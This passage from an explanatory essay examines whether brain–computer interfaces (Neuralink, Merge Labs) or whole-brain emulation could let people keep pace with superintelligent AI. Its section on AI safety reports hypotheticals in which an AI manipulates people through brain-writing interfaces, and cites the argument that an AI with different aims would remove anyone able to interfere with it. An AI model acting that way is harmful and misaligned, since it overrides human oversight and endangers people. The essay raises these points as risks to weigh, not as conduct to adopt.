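Explaining proofs and inventing concepts look less secure. A company can use Lean to mark a model's proofs during training, but not its explanations, which is probably one reason so many of OpenAI's manuscripts are hard to read. A computer can, however, measure some of what makes a concept good. A useful concept often makes many proofs shorter, so a company that trained a model to find short proofs might also get new concepts.

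Anyone who wants to know why a theorem holds has to learn it themselves and cannot delegate that to a machine. This may take long training, and Klainerman worries that doctoral students will let AI do the exercises they would have learned from. Even people who do learn the mathematics could end up as onlookers who understand discoveries they had no part in making.

Mathematicians have some say in how companies publish results but very little in how fast machines produce them. OpenAI set up an independent advisory group in September but said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal progress. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group asked AI companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI left them out of its October release. That month, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians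 to stop working with OpenAI. If they all did, the company would lose their advice and their willingness to check its results, but its models could go on proving theorems.

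## Neuralink and Merge Labs: whether brain–computer interfaces would let people keep up

Several founders of technology companies think people could keep pace with AI by connecting their brains to it. A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in clinical trials. These devices have allowed people with paralysis to control computers, move robotic arms and communicate. Joining a superintelligence would require a device that let a healthy person take part in its thinking.

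### The case for merging

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore wants people and machines to form one team whose members all care about each other. He doubts that anyone can stop superhuman AI. In his view, people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

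Altman uses the word "merge" loosely: it could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. In his 2017 essay he thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. On that definition, people can merge with machines while losing control to them, which is closer to watching than to joining. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later essay in which he still expects that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them, which The Nation (2026) finds hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay.

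Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with speed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes Neuralink's stated vision as increasing the bandwidth between people and machines to achieve symbiosis with AI. In such accounts, people think faster than they can type or speak, and an implant would bypass the hands and voice. Ray Kurzweil goes further. He predicts that in the late 2030s tiny robots will connect the cortex to artificial neurons in the cloud, where some of a person's thinking would take place.

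The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the audience at TED 2026 in Vancouver that they would eventually choose to have a chip in their brains. In an excerpt republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he predicts that a colleague will get one first and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with."

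Phoenix could be right even if Musk is wrong. An implant that made office workers 20 percent faster might spread to every office in a city without bringing anyone noticeably closer to a superintelligence. For Musk to be right, the effect would have to be much larger and keep growing as the machines improved.

### What Neuralink's patients can do

Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record them, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. An implant about the size of a coin sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. When the patient tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex fire in a pattern that software translates into cursor movements.

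Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first recipient of Neuralink's implant in January 2024. He had previously used a computer by tapping its screen with a stick in his mouth, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of him for LIFE magazine. Some of the implant's threads in his brain later pulled back. Neuralink changed its methods and reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

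The implant has about 1,000 electrodes. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that this many can capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain. Aleph is developing a competing technology, but it reasonably explains that a small sample from the right place is enough to control a cursor, whereas thoughts involve activity all over the brain.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink has moved more slowly than it told investors it would. According to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by fans, the company had planned 38 implants by the end of 2025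 but carried out 19, and had planned 117 by the end of 2026.

Most of the performance figures come from Neuralink itself. It measures cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants have matched or passed that, and that one of them, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a digital keyboard. The company next aims for 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation, in a trial for people who have lost their speech.

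Everyday use can be much slower. In TechYes' *Neuralink bcis bet* (2026), a reporter describes talking with Brad Smith, a participant who spells out his answers with the cursor. Smith took 77 seconds to write 16 words, about 12 words a minute. He said the implant had changed his life for the better, and a slow answer matters a great deal to someone who could not otherwise give one. A person with working hands would gain almost nothing from a cursor as fast as a mouse, and would need brain surgery to get it.

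All these results involve reading from the brain. Neuralink also plans to write to it with Blindsight, a device for people who are completely blind. In January, Musk said the device was ready to launch once regulators approved it and that its resolution might be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026).

### What Merge Labs hopes to build

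Neuralink's threads have to sit close to neurons to pick up clear spikes, but pushing them deeper risks more damage and scarring, which weakens the signal over time. Each implant also covers only one area of the brain. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, aims to avoid both problems, and announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes Merge's plan to combine ultrasound with specially made proteins.

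Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain. Active neurons draw more blood, and moving blood changes the returning sound waves, so ultrasound can track neural activity even though it doesn't detect spikes. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this method distinguishes details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A scanner can take an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood responds so slowly that the method can only follow changes over one or two seconds. Someone talking at 140 words a minute says two to five words in that time.

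Merge Labs hopes the proteins will solve this by making neurons' own activity show up on ultrasound. The company hasn't said how it would get them into the brain. Core Memory assumes it would use gene therapy, but notes that no existing one could spread widely enough. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work will probably take many years, and Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) estimates that solid results will realistically take more than a decade.

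Other companies are trying to leave the skull intact. In June 2026, Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living human brain taken through the skull. The image shows where the vessels are, but a device would still have to turn changes in blood flow into signals a computer could use.

So far, ultrasound has been more useful for stimulating the brain than for reading it. Doctors already use focused ultrasound to treat Parkinson's disease, and Knutsson notes in *China's ultrasound brain tech race heats up* that interpreting brain signals is far more complex than delivering stimulation. Avvenire describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated a region deep in the brains of people with severe opioid addiction for 20 minutes, and their cravings were weaker for up to 90 days. This could become a valuable treatment, but reducing a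 craving takes far less precision than conveying a proof, and nobody has used a brain interface to give a person a thought of any complexity.

### Ten bits a second

In 1993, Vinge thought a direct link to the brain would be very useful to stroke victims even at 100 bits a second, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. The table compares these rates with Neuralink's results. The figures for text assume six characters per word, including the space, and one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English.

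| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Neuralink participants typing 40 words a minute | about 4 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's fastest reported cursor control | over 10 |
| Conversation at 140 words a minute | about 14 |
| Vinge's useful link for stroke victims | 100 |
| Vinge's estimate for the optic nerve | about 1,000,000 |

The best implants have reached about a tenth of Vinge's lower figure, and patients already find them useful. Going much higher may be difficult even with better electrodes. Jiang cites a survey by Zheng and Meister which found that people type, move, perceive and remember at surprisingly similar rates, typically around 10 bits a second. The survey counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, so for typing it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

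A healthy eye therefore takes in about 100,000 times as much information as a person expresses through choices. Most of it never affects what the person does. For the same reason, a faster connection would do little for a mathematician facing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. The optic nerve can already deliver the text quickly enough, but the mathematician would still have to work out what it means.

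Jiang separates three quantities that the word "bandwidth" often covers: the signals an interface can record, the brain states a computer can distinguish in them, and the information a person can use or express. More electrodes record more signals, but may add little to what a person can use or express. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Trained movements and the sense of touch handle the rest, so an interface that bypassed the fingers would save some effort but would not speed up the decisions.

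Jiang doubts that people think much faster than their bodies let them act, partly because of how brains evolved. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies, possibly because the brain must keep time with muscles whose speed has changed little. This evidence is suggestive at best. Jiang accepts that every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies, and that nobody knows how fast any hidden stream of thought might be.

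Implants could help to settle whether the limit is in the brain or the body. If participants with better electrodes could make deliberate choices at 50 or 100 bits a second, the body would be a large part of the limit. Neuralink's best published scores are close to those people get with an ordinary computer mouse, which fits the idea of a limit in the brain. They also fit the simpler explanation that the implant is an early model and moving a cursor is a poor test of thought.

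In the blog post *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya argues that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". A bonobo's eyes, ears and hands carry about as much information as a person's, so he concludes that the difference in ability must come from how the brain is organised.

An advocate could reply that the bonobo would have an AI to help it, and that writing and computers have long let people do things their brains alone could not. The bonobo and the AI might prove theorems together, but the AI would be doing the mathematics and would do it equally well without the bonobo. An interface makes someone part of a superintelligence only if their brain contributes to the thinking.

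### When part of the work has to pass through a brain

Suppose a person does a share h of a job, measured by time, and a machine does the rest. If the machine becomes s times as fast, the job takes

h + (1 − h)/s

of its original time. However large s becomes, the person's share remains, so the whole job can never run more than 1/h times as fast. If the person does 10 percent, a machine that becomes 100 times as fast speeds up the job 9.2 times, and an infinitely fast machine would speed it up only tenfold. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can help.

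An interface that makes the person k times as fast raises the limit on the overall speedup from 1/h to k/h. In this example, doubling the person's speed raises the limit from 10 to 20. To reach a thousandfold speedup with the same division of labour, the person would have to become at least 100 times as fast. Someone limited to 10 bits a second would then have to make choices at 1,000 bits a second. Adding people helps only where they can work at the same time without waiting for one another.

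A person who gave each of Anthropic's 30,000 research agents one second of attention would need more than eight hours. An interface that doubled the person's speed would halve that time, but Anthropic could cancel the gain by running twice as many agents. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav makes the general point that interfaces seem to give people a constant advantage, which disappears once the AI has improved by the same factor. If AI doubled in capability every year, an interface that made people twice as capable would keep them level for one year.

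For niplav, the harder problem is competition. Once the machine is ahead in most of the skills a task needs, the person becomes the bottleneck, and a company that leaves people out can overtake one that keeps them in. Phoenix's prediction depends on the same pressure. If workers have to accept implants because their rivals have them, their employers will also have to consider doing without workers altogether. The pressure to merge would be strongest while a person with an implant was still more useful than a machine alone, and the history of chess suggests that this period would be temporary.

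### If people supply only the goals

The 1/h limit matters much less if people choose the goals and leave the steps to the machine. A 100-word instruction contains about 600 bits, which a person can produce in a minute at 10 bits a second. If the machine then works on it for a week, the person has done about one ten-thousandth of the job and hardly slows it down.

This reply keeps a role for people but removes most of the reason for an implant. Typing the same instruction at 40 words a minute would take two and a half minutes, and the extra minute and a half makes no difference to a week's work. Short instructions can also convey a lot. Jiang points out that a brief sentence works because both speakers already share a language, a history and a situation. An AI that knew a person well could do a lot with a few words, and it could get to know them through ordinary conversation.

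Most of the time spent setting a good goal goes to understanding the options, and an interface that only transmits decisions faster doesn't speed that up. Also, a person who sets a machine's goals without sharing in its reasoning is directing it rather than joining it.

### Whether a closer connection would make AI safer

Blania told Core Memory that if very capable AI arrives, people will need a way to use it to become more creative and understand things better, and that a device for this is as important as the AI itself. In *Phase Lock*, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) argues that people's ability to understand and govern AI isn't growing with its capabilities, because they are trying to direct it through keyboards and screens. He expects constraining AI from outside to work for a few more years. After that, he thinks only integration will last, with AI learning what people want directly from brain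 signals instead of inferring it from what they write.

Some uses of brain–computer interfaces could help. In one proposal that niplav discusses, a person follows an AI's reasoning as it happens and spots undesirable plans. In another, people with interfaces do the long-term planning and AI handles the short-term work. But someone at a keyboard could do nearly all of this, though more slowly. If nobody knows what kind of supervision makes an AI safe, supervising it faster won't make it much safer. Developers trying to make AI more powerful could also buy the same interfaces. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued work on interfaces about one and a half times as much as before, but still didn't consider it a serious approach to making AI safe.

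A brain prepares words that the person decides not to say and actions that the person then cancels, so an AI that learned from raw brain signals might learn to satisfy impulses that people reject. Jiang argues that these signals become a person's own expression only once the person has selected and confirmed them. But if people had to confirm each signal, the speed of their decisions would again limit how fast the AI could learn.

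An AI that could write to a person's brain would also have a new way to manipulate them. niplav doubts that brains have much defence against interference at the level of neurons. People have had far more practice at resisting manipulation through speech. A device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, but niplav argues that an AI with different aims would still have a reason to remove any person who could interfere with its actions. Altman's hope for a single team has the same weakness, because exchanging information faster doesn't give two parties the same aims.

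Pugnet's argument also has a timing problem. He writes that people have only a brief period to settle the terms of integration before AI becomes too powerful to steer. If useful interfaces are more than a decade away, people will need some other way to control AI until then. Kurzweil's timetable leaves a similar gap.

### Adding capacity to the brain

An interface might do more than speed up communication between a brain and a computer. If it could write to the brain well enough, artificial neurons could give a person more memory or new ways of reasoning, so the person's share of the work would no longer be slow. This is the best answer to the 1/h limit because that slow share is what causes the limit.

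It is also the furthest from anything in a clinical trial. Vinge thought that using the optic nerve at a million bits a second would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous, very precisely placed web of electrodes. Adding a channel to those the brain already has would be "vastly more intractable". He suspected that the brain might have to grow up with the new connections, and suggested starting with animal embryos. If he was right, today's adults would be too old to benefit.

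Serruya takes a similar view of what real enhancement would need. He proposes extra neural tissue, organised like the brain's own circuits, that would develop alongside the brain. Neuralink received a patent on a partly similar design in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that would be grown outside the body and laid on the surface of the cortex, where they would extend into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them. The patent doesn't show that the design works. Even if it does, the new neurons would serve as a connection to the brain and might not improve anyone's reasoning.

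Writing a skill into the brain is harder still. A pianist's ability depends on hand size, finger strength and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Jiang argues that a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit all of these in the recipient. Brain stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas, which would matter more for keeping up with a superintelligence, would be easier to write than physical skills.

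If someone added a large artificial part to a brain, the original part could become the less capable of the two. The reasoning from chess would then apply within a single brain, and the biological neurons would improve the result only if their corrections to the artificial part helped more than their mistakes hurt. Replacing the biological part as well would remove the bottleneck, which is why some advocates regard uploading as the fuller form of merging. It would also make it less clear that the resulting mind was the person who had wanted to join.

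### Who would get an interface, and who would control it

Implants are a long way from being available to everyone. The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* quotes Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, as saying that "high-volume" production realistically means hundreds to low thousands of implants a year for now, and perhaps tens of thousands eventually. At 50,000 a year, giving implants to a million people would take 20 years. Merge Labs wants to reach as many people as possible with a less invasive approach, but if its gene therapy cost $200,000 a person, treating a million people would cost $200 billion.

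The devices would therefore have few early users, and once healthy people could buy them, those users would probably be rich. Vinge's reviewer feared such an elite, and niplav considers a small group of enhanced people the most likely result of any attempt to make some people superintelligent. These people might handle their new abilities badly or become "drunk with power". The danger depends on how much the devices improve their users' abilities. Moving a cursor as fast as with a mouse would make nobody powerful, but a tenfold gain in research ability that only a thousand people could afford would be a serious political problem.

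If the devices became cheap, people might have trouble refusing them. Phoenix's comparison with smartphones leaves out that an owner can switch a phone off or throw it away, while an implant requires surgery to put in or take out. Some of the gains would also cancel out, as they did among Go professionals who all studied with AI. Workers who got implants to outperform their colleagues could lose that advantage once their colleagues had them too.

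An implant in the motor cortex mostly reveals the movements a person intends to make. An interface that covered the whole brain, as Merge Labs hopes to build, could reveal much more. According to Jiang, the things better recordings could pick up include attention, emotion, fatigue and words a person has prepared but not spoken. A speech implant already has to distinguish what its user is trying to say from what they are merely reading or imagining. Recording more of the brain would make an interface useful for thinking, but it would also make the data more dangerous if an employer or a police force obtained it. People might be able to protect themselves by having the device process signals locally and send out only what they have confirmed, but this would limit how much the machine could learn from them.

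The machine half raises a different problem because someone else would probably own it. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and also builds the kind of AI that the device would connect to. If Kurzweil's artificial neurons ran in the cloud, part of a person's reasoning would depend on a company's servers, and the company could change the software, raise the price or cut off the service. Prediction adds a subtler dependence. Interfaces can already speed up communication by guessing intended words, but as the guesses get longer, users increasingly approve the interface's words instead of composing their own.

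Users could reduce this dependence if the law let them inspect the software, refuse updates and move to another provider. But few of them could check the reasoning of a system far more intelligent than they were. People who joined on a company's terms might take part in superintelligent thinking but have less control over it than the company's managers, who could give it instructions without an implant.

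## Brain emulation from fly to human: whether minds could be copied into computers in time

An implant can speed up the connection to a brain, but the brain still works at its own pace. Chalmers (2014) concludes in *Mind Uploading* that, in the long run, people who want to match machines in speed and capacity "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely".

He describes two ways of doing so. Artificial parts could replace the brain piece by piece, or researchers could scan the brain, run a model of it on a computer and then improve the model. Scanning is closer to existing science, but many people expect that the first scanning method to work will be one that destroys the brain. Whether the copy would be conscious, or would be the same person, becomes a practical question only when somebody can make a copy.

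### From a dead brain to a running model

Emulating a brain takes six steps:

1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick.
2. Electron microscopes photograph each section in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
3. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
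4. Researchers work out how each cell behaves. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how readily each one fires. Researchers have to estimate these from recordings of living neurons and from the molecules in the tissue.
5. A computer runs the equations for all the neurons together, ideally with a simulated body attached.
6. Researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with those of a living animal, using recordings that they kept out of the model.

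Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any method, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was gone. A chatbot that only sounds like a person would therefore not allow that person to join a superintelligence.

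### From the worm to the human brain

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with figures from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led the report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands |
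| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | small samples in patients |

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and sceptics point out that nobody has built a convincing digital worm since. In the 2026 blog post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Schons writes that the most advanced model crawls but can't learn, and attributes this to a shortage of recordings. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, so researchers have recorded fewer than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. The lack of a convincing digital worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence against larger emulations than it seems, because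 small animals aren't necessarily easy to record.

Work on the fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium finished mapping the wiring of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Correcting the first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Two maps published in 2026 also cover the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, published in June, which has about 160,000 neurons and suggests that local circuits control many movements without a single command centre in the brain. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes the second, published in September, which covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male.

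Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. They gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied the strength of every connection by a single constant, found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the firing roughly matched recordings from real flies. A model this crude should not have worked unless the wiring carries much of the information. But Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. The method may therefore work less well on a mouse, and even less well on a person being copied to preserve their memories.

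The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, close to the number in a fly's brain, but ten times as many synapses as the fly's brain. People have corrected only a small fraction of the tracing. In the human sample, they have fully corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Mapping can continue for as long as the money lasts because fixed tissue can be stored. Recording is harder to scale because the animal has to be alive. Light doesn't reach far into a brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from flies and fish how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to brains that nobody can record in full. One collaboration has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish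 and then scanned the same fish, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Nobody knows whether such rules carry over to mammals, and this looks like the least certain of the six steps.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion human neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the model had almost none of a human brain's data. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan in which the smallest visible detail was vastly larger than a cell, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

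### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In the same announcement, Eon Systems (2026) promised that a good human upload could run faster than real time and "keep up with AI".

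Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from two days later, makes much more modest claims. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a virtual leg or dust on an antenna activated the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spread through the brain model. Software then turned the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body into instructions such as "go forward". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs.

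The team set some of the links between brain and body by hand. The model had no hunger and virtually no hormones, and it didn't learn. The company conceded that the activity in the fly's visual system, which took up much of the video, was "somewhat 'decorative'" and had little effect on what the fly did.

Critics objected that the body was producing most of the behavior. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the blog Preserving Hope, points out that the video would have looked much the same if a short script had replaced the brain, telling the body to groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team made a similar point by experiment. They connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports.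 Their training method may have differed from Eon's, but if a fly's body can walk with a worm's brain, its walking is poor evidence about any brain attached to it. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy".

One better test is whether a digital fly keeps track of its heading as a real fly does, with a ring of neurons in which the active spot moves round as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* raises this question, and also whether the digital fly carries the memories of one individual. An easier test is to scramble the wiring. If the fly forages just as well with random connections, the connectome contributed nothing. Neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell.

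The September map set off another round of videos, including one of a model of a fly's brain playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that the video's author had overtrained the model on a single track and that it barely used the fly's visual input. In mid-September he concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

### What a mouse and a human would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. When Schons read this, he thought brain emulation was absurd. He changed his mind after three advances. Researchers can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also mark each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to follow. And a Google program called PATHFINDER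 reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which alone would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million.

Schons now thinks that the whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. A working emulation would cost more:

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | How far off Schons thinks he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish larva | in 3 to 8 years | about $100 million | not given |
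| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The dates for the mouse and the human assume that the smaller emulation succeeds first. With the longest delay in the table, a human emulation would arrive near the end of the century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. In March, however, Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is hard to believe, given that a large American programme hopes to have scanned only a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028.

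The field has missed ambitious goals before. The European Union's Human Brain Project started in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade. It took over some aims of an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. Several of those aims proved harder than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

Even if human brain emulation succeeded on Schons's schedule, nobody could use it to join a superintelligence. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so the first human one would be a generic human without any particular person's memories. Copying a chosen person would require scanning that person's brain, and he estimates that the wiring diagram alone would cost tens of billions of dollars for each brain after the first, or more than $10 trillion for a thousand people.

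### Nineteen doublings

Going from the fly brain's 140,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion takes about 19 doublings (log₂ 614,000 ≈ 19.2). As a rough illustration, if each doubling took two years, mapping would progress from the fly brain in 2024 to the human brain in about 2062, 38 years later. The mouse brain would come about halfway through, after nine doublings.

The two-year doubling time is an assumption, and progress so far has been slower. Getting from the worm's map to the fly's took 38 years, in which the number of neurons mapped doubled only about nine times, or once every four years or more. At that pace, a map of the human brain would be about 80 years away. Schons's date in the late 2040s would require a doubling about every 15 months.

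There are reasons to expect progress to speed up somewhat. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for a fly, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more funding could help a lot. But larger brains have neurons that take longer to map. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The illustration also counts only neurons in a diagram, and researchers would still have to work out what those neurons do.

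### What AI can speed up, and what arrives first

AI has already transformed the tracing, and better models might soon finish that job. Schons doubts that the rest will speed up nearly as much, because it consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many of them chemical. These slower steps would limit the overall speedup, just as a slow person limits a team with a fast machine. If a quarter of the 38 years went on laboratory work that AI could not speed up, the work would still take nine and a half years even with infinitely fast AI.

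More equipment can shorten some of that work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and that a three-month scan would take about four times as many of both. But the chemical preparation takes several weeks no matter how many people work on it. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse beforehand. Scanning destroys the brain, so they could not go back to record a molecule they later found they needed.

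The same post estimates that, with superintelligent AI available from the start, all this would take six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and quite possibly more than a year. The author made these estimates with the help of an AI model, and some of the inputs are little better than guesses. A superintelligence might find a faster way to scan a brain, but the post gives a decent reason to doubt it: any method would have to extract an enormous amount of information from structures about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue.

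If the forecasts are roughly right, superintelligence will come sooner than human brain emulation. Clark thinks an AI system will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, about 20 years before Schons's date for a human emulation. The order would stay the same even if his forecast were wrong by a decade, or if an intelligence explosion took ten years to get from automated research to superintelligence. A long enough delay to AI could reverse the order. So could spending on emulation at a scale close to that of AI spending, but nobody is proposing that.

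If superintelligence came before uploading, people couldn't use uploading to keep up with an intelligence explosion or to control it, because the explosion would already be over. They would have to get through the arrival of superintelligence with the brains they have now, and only then ask it to help copy them. The superintelligence would help if it already cared about what they wanted or if they could still tell it what to do, but in either case the most dangerous part would already have gone well. Otherwise, the offer of an upload would be worth very little, since people would have to trust the same machine to report whether the copy was faithful.

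Someone who expects to die before human brains can be emulated could have their brain preserved. The tissue might last long enough, but the person would depend entirely on future people or machines to scan it.

### Hanson's economy of copies

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson, an adviser to Eon, considers what would happen if emulations came before other machines as capable as people. He describes an economy in which emulated people, whom he calls ems, do nearly all the work.

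Its main mechanism is cheap copying. Raising and training a human worker takes 20 years or more, so the supply of workers responds slowly when wages rise. A company can copy a trained em in the time it takes to transfer the file. Suppose an hour of an em's work is worth $50 and running the em costs $10 an hour. Each extra copy earns the company $40 an hour, so companies keep making copies until another hour of work is worth only about $10. Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy, however talented the ems are. Humans who work for a living would face the same competition.

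Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people, because employers would repeatedly copy the best worker for each kind of job. Faster hardware would also let ems think much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, an em would experience a year in less than nine hours.

The mechanism starts to work only when an em costs less than a person, and the first ems would cost far more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the hardware for one emulation at human speed at 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of all the synapses in memory. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, an em on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. To compete with someone who earns $40 an hour, it would have to become a thousand times cheaper. That takes about ten halvings of the cost, or 20 years if each halving takes two years. The usual comparison between fast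 transistors and slow neurons also overstates the computer's advantage, because a computer needs millions of operations a second to model one neuron, which uses up most of its extra speed.

Governments could keep wages up by limiting copies, as professions keep fees up by limiting entry. But anyone who broke the limit would make a lot of money, and the copies could run on hardware in any country that allowed them. Hanson's ems might still enjoy their lives, and those who owned property could live on more than their wages. But becoming an ordinary em would hardly count as joining a superintelligence, since an em is only as clever as the person it came from and has less bargaining power than that person had if it competes with a million equally good rivals.

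### Emulations against minds designed from scratch

Hanson's economy is vulnerable because someone could build a better worker than an em. Evolution shaped the human brain to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and look after a body, which an em doesn't have. Engineers could design a mind for a computer without those requirements. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. At 20,000 chips each, the same number of emulations would need 200 million chips, twice the world total in one forecast for the end of 2027. If AI comes first, designed minds will already be in place when the first em is ready to work.

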